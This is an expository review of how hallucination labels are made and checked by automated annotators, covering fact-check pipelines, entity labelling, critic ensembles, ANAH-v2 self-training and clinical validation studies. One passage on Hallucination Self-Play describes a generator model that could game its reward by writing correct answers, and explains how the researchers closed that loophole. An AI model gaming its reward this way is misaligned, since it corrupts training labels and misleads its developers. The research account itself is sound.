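"Not enough information" can also mean that the annotator had the evidence and didn't use it. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a small open-weight model and 293 claims, some written from Wikipedia and others taken from real life with evidence from the web. The researchers first made the search easy by storing only passages that the datasets' human annotators had selected. A single search then found all the necessary evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any.

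The system still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence should have settled. The model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. It gave no verdict on 15 of these, and an automatic consistency check overruled its verdict on the other 18.

One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to their country's prosperity. The search found a sentence describing the holiday as a tribute to those contributions. The model correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was false, but it entered "supported" as the verdict. The consistency check requires at least one supporting passage for a "supported" verdict. It found none, so it changed the label to "not enough information".

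Such checks are meant to catch unsupported verdicts. On the real-life claims, they lowered accuracy by six points to 65.0%. Ten other models, given fixed sets of evidence, also declined to answer or had their verdicts overruled, so the problem isn't limited to one small model.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues ran into a similar fault. Their annotator listed "The magazine issued an apology" as a hallucination in a summary about *Rolling Stone*, then explained underneath that the article supported it. The software read only the list, so the sentence stayed flagged. This fault may have affected 1.7% of all flagged stretches of text.

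Search matters more when the evidence is hard to find. Pavlíček and colleagues repeated the test with about 20 million Wikipedia passages and a full archive of web pages for each real-life claim, and accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. They also tried several systems that plan follow-up searches, including an agent that chooses its own search tools, but none recovered the loss. With the small stores, these systems had needed two to nine times as many model calls as a single search, without a consistent gain.

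### Labelling entities instead of claims

Labels on reworded claims are hard to map onto tokens, and *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* avoids this problem by labelling entity spans in the original text. Claude 4 Sonnet picks out the spans, searches the web, and returns each one with a label and a short note on what it found.

Five open-weight models wrote the answers and were told to include as many specific names, dates and numbers as possible. The prompts came from LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 prompts, and from a new set ten times as large. The new prompts cover specialised topics, famous people, research literature and landmark US court cases. Lesser-known cases were unsuitable because the models mostly refused to discuss them.

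Claude's instructions call for short spans, such as "Sarah Chen" rather than "Dr. Sarah Chen from MIT", that match the answer word for word. An entity is correct only if it exists and fits the sentence, so a real journal is incorrect if it never published the paper. Claude should ignore technicalities and look for what the model has plainly made up. When it can't confirm a specific or obscure detail, it should choose "Insufficient Information" rather than guess.

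That last instruction matters because the pipeline later counts "Insufficient Information" as hallucinated, even though it is a cautious label for Claude to give. A true detail that appears only in a printed archive therefore ends up with the same label as an invented one.

In the Haagensen biography, the spans would include "Cabeleira", "Fernando Meirelles" and "four Academy Awards". Each token in a span gets the span's label, so a detector can learn from every one of them.

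Span boundaries aren't always precise. Half of the spans in one set of answers were no longer than five tokens, and 90% were no longer than 13. Many of the longest came from sentences in which every name is real but the relation between them may be false, such as "never ratified by the U.S. Senate due to opposition from Senator Henry Jackson". Claude can't attribute an error like that to a single name, so it marks the whole phrase. This catches some false relations that a strict definition of an entity would miss, but it also labels several words as hallucinated that aren't wrong in themselves.

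Claude sometimes hallucinates too. In one example, it reported an error in a sentence about Accel Partners investing $5 million in Facebook, but the answer never mentioned Accel Partners. The pipeline discards any span it can't match to the answer's text. This removes invented spans, but it can't correct a wrong label on a real one.

### Auditing the entity labels

The human check, which found 84% agreement on 50 spans, covers only spans that Claude had already picked out, so it can't show how many hallucinations Claude missed. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* describes a test for this that uses planted errors. A model rewrote Wikipedia passages in a conversational style so that Claude couldn't just recognise the text. A model then changed details such as dates, numbers and the sources of quotations, and the researchers recorded every change.

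The 100 altered passages contained 904 planted errors, and the pipeline caught 729 of them, a recall of 80.6%. It correctly labelled every span it marked that overlapped a planted error, so the 175 errors it missed were all ones it never picked out for checking. A more thorough first step might have caught them, but a better search engine wouldn't have.

The pipeline also flagged 15.8% of the entities it picked out from unchanged text. As with GPT-5 mini's labels, such errors matter more when hallucinations are rare. If 10% of entities are hallucinated, the rates in this test imply a precision of 36% and an estimated hallucination rate of 22%. If 30% are hallucinated, precision rises to 69% and the estimated rate is 35%.

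Real answers may be harder to check than answers with planted errors. A planted error in a fact from Wikipedia contradicts a page that the search can easily find. But when a model invents a research paper, there is no paper to find, so the annotator has to infer the error from an empty search.

A final check replaced Claude 4 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4, a larger model, as the annotator on 224 answers. It measured how well two probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, predicted each annotator's labels, but it didn't compare the labels one by one. The measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated entity gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. With Opus labels, AUC rose from 0.910 to 0.923 for one probe and from 0.933 to 0.941 for the other.

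So the choice of annotator made little difference to the probes' scores. This doesn't show that the two annotators agree, since they could differ on many entities and still produce similar averages. They could also share mistakes, because they are models from the same company and were given the same instructions.

### Combining several critiques

Web search is little help in finding algebra mistakes. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* describes TokenHD, a pipeline that labels errors in mathematical reasoning by combining the outputs of four critic models: OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1, and two open-weight models, QwQ-32B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Each critic reads a problem and a solution, without outside evidence, and quotes the parts of the solution it classifies as wrong.

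Critics often misquote the solution, usually by changing a line break or the layout of a formula. On average across the four critics, 64% of quotations matched the solution exactly, and for the DeepSeek model 27% did. Discarding the quotations that don't match, as the entity pipeline does, would lose many labels. TokenHD has o4-mini find the passage each critic meant, in up to three attempts, which raises the average match rate to 98%.

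Software then gives each token a 1 if it overlaps a quoted error and a 0 if it doesn't. Each critic reviews the same solution several times, and its score for a token is the average over those reviews. If *a*ₖ is the score from critic *k*, the combined score is

*s* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + *w*₃*a*₃ + *w*₄*a*₄

where the weights add up to 1. The simplest choice is a weight of 0.25 for every critic. TokenHD instead learns the weights from a small set of solutions that stronger models have labelled, choosing those that minimise the squared difference between the combined scores and the stronger models' labels. This gives o4-mini a weight of about 0.60, GPT-4.1 about 0.30 and QwQ-32B about 0.09, which leaves almost nothing for the DeepSeek model.

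Suppose o4-mini flags a token in every review and the other three critics never do. The token scores 0.25 with equal weights, below the cut-off of 0.5, and 0.60 with learned weights. If the other three always flag a token and o4-mini never does, the score is 0.75 with equal weights and about 0.40 with learned weights. With learned weights, o4-mini therefore determines the result when its reviews all agree, and the other critics can change it only when o4-mini flags the token in some reviews but not others.

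The next table gives the gain in F1 on solutions that contain errors. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), here counted over tokens and multiplied by 100.

| Critics combined | Equal weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 60.21 | 78.16 |
| Without the DeepSeek model | 66.75 | 78.76 |
| GPT-4.1 and o4-mini only | 69.97 | 78.77 |

Each weak critic makes the labels worse when all critics are weighted equally. Used alone, o4-mini scored between 68 and 76 on four sets of maths problems, so a plain average of all four critics may well be worse than the best one alone. Learned weights avoid most of that damage, and the two weakest critics then add nothing measurable. Both methods flagged almost no tokens in solutions without errors.

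These F1 scores measure agreement with labels from GPT-5 and o3, two stronger OpenAI models that would have been too expensive to run on all the training data. Any mistakes that both models make remain in the labels. Maths problems have known answers, which provide one independent check. If a solution reaches the wrong answer but the critics found no errors, they must have missed something, so TokenHD discards that solution.

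## Training an annotator on labels it produced itself

TokenHD and the entity pipeline both depend on large commercial models for their labels. A cheaper approach is to train a small open-weight model on human labels, have it label many new answers, and train its successor on those labels. *ANAH-v2* (Gu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to hallucinations, using ANAH for the human labels, and presented it as a form of scalable oversight. The 196,930 answers that one person would need 33 years to label come from this project.

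The work dates from July 2024 and its models are now old, but the paper measures separately what each part of the method contributes.

### Three questions per sentence

The annotator receives a question, one sentence of an answer and a reference document, and chooses among ANAH's four labels. The earlier ANAH annotators did everything in a single reply. Gu and colleagues turned the task into a dialogue with three turns:

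1. Does the sentence contain a fact that somebody could check? If not, the label is "no fact" and the dialogue ends. "I hope my reply is helpful", from the Khayyam answer, would get no further than this.
2. Which passages in the document bear on the sentence? The annotator copies them out, including any that conflict with the sentence, or reports that there are none.
3. Judged against those passages, is the sentence free of hallucination, contradictory or unverifiable?

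The first new annotator scored 84.85%, while ANAH-20B, an older annotator with almost three times as many parameters, scored 81.01%. Gu and colleagues credit this format with the lead. But the 84.85% comes from a vote over many attempts at each sentence. With one attempt, the new annotator scored 81.67%, compared with 79.92% for ANAH-7B, an older annotator built on the same base model as the new one. The format may therefore add about two points, but this estimate is rough because the old and new annotators seem to have had different test sets.

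### The labelling loop

The training method is based on expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical algorithm for fitting a model when some of the data is missing. EM alternates between using the current model to estimate the missing data and refitting the model to the completed data. Here, the labels are the missing data.

Let *x* be an input, made up of the question, the sentence and the document. Let *y* = (*f*, *r*, *h*) be the full annotation, where *f* records whether the sentence contains a fact, *r* is the set of copied passages and *h* is the label. The annotator's parameters are θ. Over all inputs *X* and annotations *Y*, the aim is to find

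θ = argmax E[log *p*(*X*, *Y* | θ)], with *Y* drawn from *p*(*Y* | *X*, θ)

In words, the method looks for parameters that make the inputs and their estimated annotations as probable as possible together.

In the expectation step, the current annotator labels each new sentence 32 times. Its outputs are partly random, so the attempts can differ. Gu and colleagues then apply self-consistency, which means keeping the output that agrees best with the rest. The label comes from a majority vote:

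ĥ = argmaxₕ Σᵢ 1[*h*ᵢ = *h*]

The bracket equals 1 when attempt *i* chose label *h* and 0 otherwise. Only the *n* attempts that chose the winning label stay in the running. Among these, the method picks the passage that is most similar to the others on average:

r̂ = argmaxᵢ (1 / (*n* − 1)) Σⱼ sim(*r*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ), summing over all *j* ≠ *i*

Here "sim" is cosine similarity, which compares two texts using lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. The value of *f* comes from the same attempt as the chosen passage.

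In a made-up example with five attempts instead of 32, the sentence to check is "The lighthouse opened in 1874." According to the document, the tower was finished in 1874, but the lamp was first lit in May 1876, when the lighthouse opened to shipping.

| Attempt | Label | Copied passage | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contradictory | "the lamp was first lit in May 1876" | 0.70 |
| 2 | Contradictory | "the lamp was first lit in May 1876, when the lighthouse opened to shipping" | 0.85 |
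| 3 | Contradictory | "the lighthouse opened to shipping" | 0.65 |
| 4 | No hallucination | "the tower was finished in 1874" | not compared |
| 5 | Unverifiable | none | not compared |

"Contradictory" wins with three of the five votes, and the other two labels get one each. The similarities between the three remaining passages are 0.9 for attempts 1 and 2, 0.8 for 2 and 3, and 0.5 for 1 and 3. Attempt 2 has the highest mean similarity, (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85, so its passage goes into the training data. That passage is also the only one of the three that contains both the date and the opening.

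In the maximisation step, a new annotator learns to reproduce the chosen annotations ŷ = (*f̂*, r̂, ĥ):

θₜ₊₁ = argmax E[log *p*(*x*, ŷ | θ)], with ŷ chosen from the attempts of annotator θₜ

ANAH-v2 keeps only the annotation with the most votes, a shortcut often called hard EM. Standard EM would weight every possible annotation by its probability.

### Three rounds

Each annotator starts from InternLM2-7B, an open-weight model from early 2024 with 7 billion parameters. Gu and colleagues first trained one on ANAH's human-corrected labels. They then had 13 more open-weight models answer the ANAH questions, both with and without the reference document. The first annotator labelled these answers, and they used its labels to train a second annotator. In the last round, they added new topics and questions, and the second annotator labelled the answers.

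| Stage | New material | Topics | Sentences in total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ANAH's human-corrected labels | 800 | 12,188 | 84.85% |
| 2 | Answers from 13 more models | 800 | 209,241 | 88.18% |
| 3 | New topics and questions | 3,172 | 822,520 | 89.55% |

People had checked only 1.5% of the labels in the final dataset. Producing the rest took roughly 26 million annotation attempts. Gu and colleagues put the computing cost, including training, at $4,128, or about half a cent per sentence, for 32 graphics processors running for about 100 hours. They estimate that people correcting GPT-4's drafts would have cost $177,237, at $0.90 per answer. The wages reported for ANAH imply about twice that, but automated annotation is far cheaper on either figure.

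Gu and colleagues measured these accuracies on a part of ANAH that they held back from the first round of training. They don't give its size, but it is almost certainly 660 sentences, because each of the 12 different accuracies in their tables for this test corresponds to a whole number of correct sentences out of 660. For the three in the table above, the counts are 560, 582 and 591.

The annotator labelled 31 more sentences correctly after the last stage than after the first, which is more than chance would easily explain. The last stage quadrupled the dataset but contributed nine of the 31, a gain that could well be due to chance.

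Some of the improvement may also come from training on the test questions. In the second round, the 13 models answered ANAH's existing questions, and the paper doesn't say whether these included the test questions. If they did, the later annotators were trained on the same questions and documents they were tested on, though with different answers.

### What each part contributed

Voting can help when the annotator labels its successor's training data and when the finished annotator is tested. Gu and colleagues tried both stages with and without voting.

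| Labels used for training | Labels on the test | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | One attempt | 83.94% | 86.67% |
| One attempt | Vote | 84.24% | 88.18% |
| Vote | One attempt | 85.15% | 88.03% |
| Vote | Vote | 88.18% | 89.55% |

Voting helped in every comparison, although some of the gains are tiny. The difference between 83.94% and 84.24% is two sentences.

Gu and colleagues also tested whether the annotator has to improve between rounds. They had the first annotator label all the new material, including the topics that the second annotator would normally have labelled. The resulting annotator scored 86.36%, compared with 89.55% for the standard method, even though both had the same amount of training data. It also did slightly worse than the Stage 2 annotator, which had a quarter as much training data, so adding hundreds of thousands more labels from the weaker annotator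 brought no gain.

By default, each round trains a fresh annotator on the old and new labels together. The last experiment instead continued training the previous annotator on the new labels alone. This lowered accuracy from 88.18% to 85.91% in the second stage and from 89.55% to 86.52% in the third, possibly because the default keeps the human-corrected labels in every round. But the two methods also start from different models, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the data from that of the starting model.

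Gu and colleagues appear to have run each of these experiments once, and the largest difference within any of them is 28 sentences. The results all point in the same direction, so they are more convincing together than individually.

### The comparison with GPT-4

Gu and colleagues report that their annotator surpasses GPT-4, which scored 86.97%. The 2.6-percentage-point gap amounts to 17 sentences out of 660. If both annotators had labelled those 660 sentences and made their errors independently, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would include zero, running from −0.9 to 6.0 points.

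However, GPT-4 may not have labelled those 660 sentences. Its score of 86.97% comes from the original ANAH paper, where Ji and colleagues report it as GPT-4's agreement with the human labels across the dataset. If the score is based on all 12,188 sentences, GPT-4's accuracy is known quite precisely and the interval narrows to between 0.2 and 5.0 points. But the two annotators would then have been tested on different sets of sentences, and the 660 could be easier or harder than the rest. Both intervals are also too narrow, because errors tend to cluster within answers.

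GPT-4 had an advantage because the human labels started from its own drafts, and the ANAH-v2 annotator had one because it took a vote over 32 attempts at each label. With a single attempt, the annotator scored 88.03%, labelling seven more of the 660 test sentences correctly than GPT-4 did. A safer claim is that the small annotator matched the GPT-4 of the time on this task. That was still useful in 2024, when labelling 800,000 sentences with GPT-4 would have been expensive.

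### Results on other datasets

Gu and colleagues also tested the annotators on two outside datasets, without training on either. Both contain wrong answers that somebody made on purpose.

In *HaluEval* (2023), ChatGPT wrote wrong answers under two styles of instruction, then picked the more plausible answer. The example that guided its choice changes "U.S. Highway 60" to "U.S. Highway 70". The other dataset, HalluQA, contains 450 trick questions in Chinese. Cheng, Sun and colleagues designed them with help from ChatGPT and GLM-130B, as described in *Evaluating Hallucinations in Chinese Large Language Models* (2023). According to a project summary on the software directory Ecosyste.ms, the next steps were to write several right and wrong answers to each question, add evidence, and remove poor examples.

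The annotators judged right and wrong answers separately. Gu and colleagues used only the question-answering part of HaluEval and only the HalluQA questions that came with a text as evidence.

| Annotator | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.05% | 62.81% |
| KnowHalu, the best earlier method | 80.70% | not reported |
| ANAH-v2, Stage 1 | 79.85% | 91.74% |
| ANAH-v2, Stage 2 | 81.24% | 92.63% |
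| ANAH-v2, Stage 3 | 81.54% | 94.44% |

The annotator reached most of this performance before any self-training. The first version, trained only on human-corrected labels, scored close to the best earlier method on HaluEval and far above GPT-4 on both datasets. Two rounds of self-training added 1.7 points on HaluEval and 2.7 on HalluQA.

GPT-4's scores are suspiciously low for a model that agreed with people on 87% of ANAH sentences. Gu and colleagues don't say whether GPT-4 had the reference documents for these tests. When Ji and colleagues tested ANAH-20B without the documents, its accuracy fell from about 81% to about 60%, so missing documents could explain a gap of this size.

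Planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones, as in the audit of the entity labels. Guerreiro and colleagues argued in 2023 that synthetic errors differ fundamentally from real translation hallucinations, according to *Fact over Fiction* (2026), a paper on Sinhala-to-English translation. Ji and colleagues had also contrasted ANAH's natural answers with HaluEval's artificial ones. Bang, Ji and colleagues warn in *HalluLens* (2025) that public test sets also tend to leak into training data. HaluEval takes its questions and correct answers from an older public dataset, so InternLM2-7B may already have been trained on some of them.

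### Why it helps at all

It isn't obvious that an annotator can learn anything from its own labels. Suppose it labels each sentence once, and a new model trains on the results. On average, the new model fits those labels best by giving every label the same probability as the annotator did, which would make it a copy of the annotator.

The theory behind expectation-maximization (EM) doesn't explain why an annotator would improve by training on its own labels. Each round of EM leaves the model explaining the observed data at least as well as before. But if only the sentences are observed, they give no reason to prefer one set of parameters over another, because the annotator's probabilities for the possible labels of each sentence add up to 1 whatever its parameters are. The improvement must therefore have another source.

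Part of the gain comes from voting. Suppose a single attempt is right 92% of the time on 85 of every 100 sentences, but only 23% of the time on the other 15, where the wrong attempts all give the same label. A single attempt is then right on about 82% of sentences. A vote over 32 attempts gets nearly all of the 85 right and nearly all of the 15 wrong, so it is right on about 85%. I invented these numbers for illustration, but the totals match the first annotator's real scores with and without voting.

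The successor then learns to give the winning label at the first attempt. *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning* (2025) describes moving the gains from repeated sampling into the model itself as the key idea behind self-training. The ANAH-v2 figures fit that description closely. With one attempt, the Stage 2 annotator scored 85.15%, about the same as the Stage 1 annotator with voting. The Stage 3 annotator scored 88.03% with one attempt, again about the same as the Stage 2 annotator with voting. Voting still raised the score at each stage, but the gain shrank from 3.2 points in the first stage to 1.5 in the last.

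Accuracy rose from 81.67% to 86.67% over the three stages even without voting, a gain of 33 correctly labelled sentences, so voting can't be the whole explanation. Students probably improve on their teachers because they don't copy them perfectly. A model that trains on hundreds of thousands of labels can't memorise each one in a single pass, so it learns what similar sentences have in common. If the teacher's mistakes are random, correct labels on similar sentences outnumber them, and the student learns the correct pattern. The new material was also more varied, with answers from 13 more models and later a wider range of topics. This may have helped, since Ji and colleagues had already found that annotators did slightly worse on topics they hadn't seen in training.

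### When it entrenches a mistake

The same process does harm when the mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose the annotator in the lighthouse example tends to accept any date that appears in the document. It finds "1874", and all 32 attempts return "no hallucination". Because the vote is unanimous, the wrong label enters the training data, along with thousands of others like it. The next annotator's only correct examples of such cases are among the human labels, so it learns to make the same mistake more consistently than the previous annotator did.

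In the hypothetical split above, a single attempt at the 15 difficult sentences is right about a quarter of the time, but after the vote almost all of their labels are wrong. Overall accuracy rises even though accuracy on those sentences falls.

One such habit might be labelling contradictory sentences as free of hallucination, the most common label. In its own test, ANAH-20B did this with 49 of 181 contradictory sentences and labelled only 100 correctly. Gu and colleagues report accuracy and F1 only for all labels together, so we can't tell whether their annotators had the same tendency, or whether three rounds of training made it stronger. They acknowledge that EM is sensitive to its starting point, which is one reason they began with human-corrected labels.

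Gu and colleagues also report no human check of the labels on the new material. The 660 test sentences come from the two older models in ANAH, whereas most of the training data comes from 13 others. They note that the annotators from all three stages rank those models in a similar order, and take this as a sign of reliability. But the later annotators learned from the earlier one's labels, so their rankings would probably be similar even if they shared a bias.

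The risk is greater when the labels come from a model's confidence, with no document to check against. *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (2025) trains a probe using a model's uncertainty in place of human labels. This works to the extent that the model is less certain when it is wrong. If the model is sure of a false statement, that statement gets the label "true", and the probe learns from the wrong label.

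Accidental patterns in training data can lead a model to state falsehoods confidently. If most people with a certain surname came from the same city, for example, the model might name that city just as confidently for someone with that surname whom it has never seen. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) argues that such patterns undermine hallucination detection. One of its tests uses invented people whose birthplaces a model has learned, then changes their middle names to create people the model has never seen. A detector has to identify which answers about birthplaces are hallucinated without access to the facts.

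One precaution is to compare a sample of the self-made labels with an outside standard before training on them. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (2026) did this for a model that describes images. On 3,407 samples, the model's labels matched those of a separate evaluation tool 87.4% of the time. Even with agreement this high, the mismatches could be concentrated in one kind of mistake.

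### Making the errors instead of finding them

Labels can also come from having a model write the hallucinations. The label is then known in advance, provided the model followed its instructions. For *HAD* (2025), GPT-4o inserted errors of specified types into correct texts, then checked the results against a list of criteria. It approved 82.3% of them, leaving 90,088 training examples. Because the same model did both jobs, a misunderstanding of an error type could survive the check. *From Detection to Diagnosis* (2026) reduces this risk by using cheap models to generate text from Wikipedia articles and groups of stronger models to annotate it. It then trains a 4-billion-parameter detector on the results.

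*Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) brought this idea closer to the ANAH-v2 loop. It uses two copies of one small model, one as a detector and the other as a generator. The detector first trains on human labels from RAGTruth, and the generator then learns to write hallucinations that the detector tends to miss. The detector checks each hallucination ten times, and the generator's reward is the share of checks that miss it, or zero if all ten do. The detector then trains on the generator's output, and the cycle repeats.

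The generator can exploit this reward by writing a correct answer. The detector usually accepts it, as it should, and the system counts this as a hallucination that got through. The detector would then train on correct answers labelled as hallucinations.

Yang and colleagues closed the loophole with checks that don't rely on the detector. An output receives a reward only if it either lacks the known correct answer to the question or names something that appears in neither the question nor the document. Evasive and trivial answers incur a penalty. In a manual check of ten outputs, nine were real hallucinations. When they removed the requirement that an output pass one of the first two checks, none were. The sample is small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

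They also tested what happens when the generator stops improving. The table gives average F1 for a 4-billion-parameter detector on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 hallucination tests.

| | Before self-play | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator keeps learning | 82.5 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Generator stays fixed | 82.5 | 83.3 | 73.6 |

The fixed generator was nearly as useful at first, but a second round with it made the detector much worse than it had been at the start. Between the two rounds, the detector's score on one set of meeting summaries fell from 84.4 to 62.6, while its scores on some other tests barely changed. Yang and colleagues argue that the detector had nothing more to learn from the fixed generator's errors. That explains why it would stop improving, but not fully why its overall score would fall by almost ten points. The detector may have learned quirks of the generator's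 writing that don't mark real hallucinations.

Self-play helps only modestly where human labels are plentiful. On RAGTruth, one round of self-play raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter detector trained directly on the human labels from 78.9 to 80.5. A version that had to work out its own written reasoning rose from 72.9 to 74.3 over three rounds, about level with GPT-4o but still below the detector trained only on human labels.

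A test made from the same synthetic data might miss a drop like the one with the fixed generator. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026), a survey, warns that coherent errors in generated text can corrupt training labels unnoticed, and that tests on held-out synthetic text can miss the failures this causes on real text. It recommends training on synthetic data but testing on real data, and notes that few of the studies it covers do so. ANAH-v2 and *Hallucination Self-Play* both meet that standard because they test on answers that models wrote in the ordinary way, with human-checked labels. A stronger test of ANAH-v2 would use a fresh sample from the 13 newer models, labelled by people who hadn't seen any model's draft labels.

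## How well automated labels match human judgement in different domains

Gu and colleagues tested ANAH-v2 on sentences that each came with an encyclopedia article containing the answer. Hospital notes and video transcripts are messier evidence, so an annotator that scores well with encyclopedia articles may not score well with them. To find out, people can label a sample from the new domain and compare their labels with the annotator's.

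Six validation studies from 2025 and 2026 cover different kinds of material. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) checked summaries of hospital stays against patients' records. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) had GPT-4o label answers to misleading questions in Arabic and English, and *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4 label answers to questions about images. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2025) used three models to check whether the YouTube videos cited by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro support the claims in its answers. *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) looked for hallucinations in the working records of AI agents that monitor industrial equipment. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 models on a single question-answering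 task.

| Domain | Study | Automated annotator | Human annotators | Sample | Agreement | Kappa | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital summaries by a model | Chung and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B with search | Three clinicians per statement | 13,290 statements, including the next row | 88.8–92.7% | – | 84.7–88.5% |
| Hospital summaries by clinicians | Chung and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B with search | Three clinicians per statement | See above | 64.9–66.8% | – | 66.6–73.3% |
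| Arabic and English questions | Alansari and colleagues | GPT-4o | One bilingual expert | 180 answers | 91.1% | 0.82 | One annotator only |
| Questions about images | Kogilathota and colleagues | GPT-4 | Three experts | 200 answers | 97% | – | Fleiss' kappa 0.89 |
| Claims citing videos | Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello | Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast | Annotator 1 | 102 claims | 80.4–90.2% | About 0.6–0.8 | 87.8% on 49 claims |
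| Claims citing videos | Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello | The same three models | Annotator 2 | 101 claims | 90.1–95.0% | 0.80–0.90 | See above |
| Industrial agents | Badave and colleagues | A prompted language model | One reviewer per record | 224 records | 78.6% | 0.46 | One annotator only |
| Questions with reference answers | Han and colleagues | 54 models | Three experts per answer | 1,994 answers | – | 0.005–0.813 | Kappa 0.801 |

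The kappas for the video claims are calculated from the error counts that Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello report, and are approximate for annotator 1. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B date from 2023 and 2024, so a current model might do better on the same samples. None of the samples consists of legal documents or program code, so it would be a mistake to apply these figures to either.

Agreement rates vary partly because some studies compare automated labels with one person's labels and others with a consensus. Suppose three people choose between two labels and each gets a random 10% of items wrong. A perfect annotator would agree with any one of them on 90% of items, but with their majority vote on 97%. GPT-4o's 91.1% is agreement with one person and GPT-4's 97% is agreement with the consensus of three, so the gap may have little to do with languages or images.

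### Hospital summaries

VeriFact checks a short narrative of a patient's hospital stay against the patient's other notes, typically about 25 of them. Llama 3.1 70B splits both the narrative and the notes into short claims. For each narrative claim, the system retrieves up to 50 claims from the notes, and Llama uses them to label the narrative claim "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed". "Not supported" covers contradictions and partial support, while "not addressed" means the notes don't mention the matter. In one example, a narrative stated that doctors had intubated a patient because of worsening septic shock. The nursing notes gave a planned procedure as the reason, so VeriFact labelled the claim "not supported".

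Chung and colleagues used records of 100 patients from a Boston hospital. Each patient had an original narrative written by a clinician and a new one that the same Llama model wrote from the notes. The researchers also ran the system on whole sentences instead of claims.

Twenty-five clinicians supplied the human labels. Three of them labelled each statement, without knowing whether it came from a person or a model. The 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling, or nearly two and a half minutes per label. The majority label became the standard, and other physicians settled the 478 statements that all three had labelled differently.

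| Statements | Two clinicians with each other | One clinician with the majority (estimate) | VeriFact with the majority | VeriFact with the majority, two labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By a model, split into claims | 88.5% | 94% | 88.8% | 89.3% |
| By a model, whole sentences | 84.7% | 92% | 92.7% | 92.8% |
| By clinicians, split into claims | 73.3% | 87% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| By clinicians, whole sentences | 66.6% | 83% | 66.8% | 78.5% |

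Chung and colleagues compare VeriFact's 92.7% with the clinicians' 88.5% and suggest that the system is better than the average clinician at checking text against a record. But the first figure is for sentences and the second is for claims. The comparison also disadvantages the clinicians, because it measures them against each other but measures VeriFact against their majority vote, which is less noisy.

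The second column of percentages estimates how often a clinician would match the majority label, which is how VeriFact is scored. When three clinicians split two to one, only one of the three pairs agrees, but two of the three clinicians match the majority. If pairs agree on a share *p* of statements, and all three clinicians rarely give different labels, the average clinician therefore matches the majority on about (1 + *p*) / 2 of statements. This estimate is slightly too high because the clinicians' own votes help to make up the majority, so a fair figure lies between the first two columns.

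By that standard, VeriFact is at the bottom of the clinicians' range on model-written claims and just above the top of it on model-written sentences. It seems about as good as an average clinician on model-written text, but it is plainly worse on clinician-written claims. All four VeriFact figures are slightly inflated, because each is the best result from 72 settings tested on the same statements.

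Everyone did worse on the clinicians' own narratives because the clinicians knew things that the dataset leaves out. They had talked to the patients and read notes from other wards, whereas the dataset contains mainly intensive-care notes and reports on scans and heart tests. Many true statements in the narratives therefore have no support in the available notes, and whoever checks them must decide whether a vaguely related note counts as support.

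The clinicians' writing style contributed to the lower agreement on their narratives, but it can't be the main reason. Almost 20% of their sentences were fragments, questions, instructions or vague remarks that can't be true or false. Only 0.4% of the claims that Llama extracted from the same narratives had this problem, yet clinicians agreed on those claims 15 percentage points less often than on claims from the model's narratives.

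The clinicians also agreed much less on negative labels than the overall percentages suggest. At least one clinician chose "not supported" for 3,402 statements, and the published agreement figures imply that all three did so for only about 4% to 8% of these. Agreement will look lower in any group of statements selected by one person's vote, but this is still very low. Most of the agreement in the table comes from statements that all three clinicians accepted, while a hospital would mainly want the system for statements that at least one of them would reject.

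In one published example, VeriFact checked the claim that a patient's altered mental state resulted from taking Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone. It retrieved a nurse's note that the patient had taken the wrong drug. It also retrieved two physicians' notes that attributed his state to an infection, and another that said his pain medication might have complicated it. VeriFact labelled the claim "supported" and cited the nurse's note, which establishes the mix-up but not that it caused his altered mental state.

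### The same verdict for different reasons

An annotator can also reach the same verdict as a clinician without noticing the same problem. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, looking at omissions rather than hallucinations. They asked whether a chatbot's answer to a medical question left out something the patient needed to know to stay safe.

In one case, a pregnant woman had asked about lifting weights. The clinician and the automated annotator both labelled the answer incomplete, which percentage agreement counts as a match, but their reasons differed. The clinician wanted a warning against weights that could drop on her abdomen. The annotator flagged missing advice on when to stop and seek care, and a missing list of conditions that rule out lifting, such as pre-eclampsia.

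DeLucia and colleagues tested three models, each with several scoring schemes, and collected 8,725 cases in which the model and the clinician both found an answer incomplete. The model and the clinician had the same core concern in 24.6% of these cases, overlapping concerns in 45.2%, and entirely different ones in 30.2%. A developer who used the model's explanations to revise the answers would often have left the clinician's concern unaddressed.

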